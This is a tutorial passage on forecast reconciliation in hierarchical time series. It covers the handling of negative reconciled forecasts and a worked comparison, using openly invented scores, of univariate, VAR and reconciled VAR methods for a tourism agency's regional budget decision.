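Negative forecasts of sales or visitors often come from reconciliation, because the amount subtracted from a small series can exceed its base forecast. Suppose the base forecasts are 89 for the total, 94 for the north and 1 for the south. Least-squares reconciliation changes them to 91, 92 and −1. If the forecaster replaces the −1 with zero, the regions no longer add up to the total. The forecaster can then add up the regions again, which gives a total of 92, or instead find the closest coherent forecasts without negative values, which are 91.5, 91.5 and 0. *Forecast Reconciliation in R* (Girolimetto, Rombouts and colleagues, 2026) describes software for the second method. Frequent negative values suggest that the weights or the base model do not suit the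 small series.

### A worked decision

The following scores are invented for a country with three states and 12 regions. There are 168 months of data and 48 one-month-ahead forecasts from fixed windows of 120 months. Each score is the average scaled squared error relative to the single-series base forecasts, so lower is better.

| Method (invented scores) | Country | States | Regions | Average of levels |
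|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base forecasts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Univariate bottom-up | 1.09 | 1.03 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| Univariate with MinT | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| VAR without cross-lags | 1.08 | 1.02 | 0.99 | 1.03 |
| VAR | 1.01 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Reconciled VAR | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

The VAR without cross-lags is about as accurate as univariate bottom-up forecasting, so shrinkage and joint estimation contribute little to the VAR's accuracy. Adding the cross-lags lowers the regional error by 8%, which points to real lagged links between the series. Reconciling the VAR forecasts leaves the regional error unchanged but lowers the country's error by 6%, so the direct forecasts of the totals contain information that the VAR forecasts lack.

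The tourism agency divides its budget among the regions. Before the test, it decided to adopt a VAR only if the regional error fell by at least 3% compared with univariate MinT and the national forecast got no worse. The reconciled VAR lowers the regional error by 7% and the national error by 4%. The test statistics are 2.6 for the regions and 0.8 for the country, against a critical value of 2.34. The regional gain is similar in the first and last 24 months, and no window produced an explosive root.

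The agency therefore chooses the reconciled VAR. If it needed only the national total, univariate MinT would be the better choice, because the 4% gain would be too uncertain to justify the extra model. The agency keeps running univariate MinT alongside the VAR for the next year to compare them on the first data that played no part in the decision.
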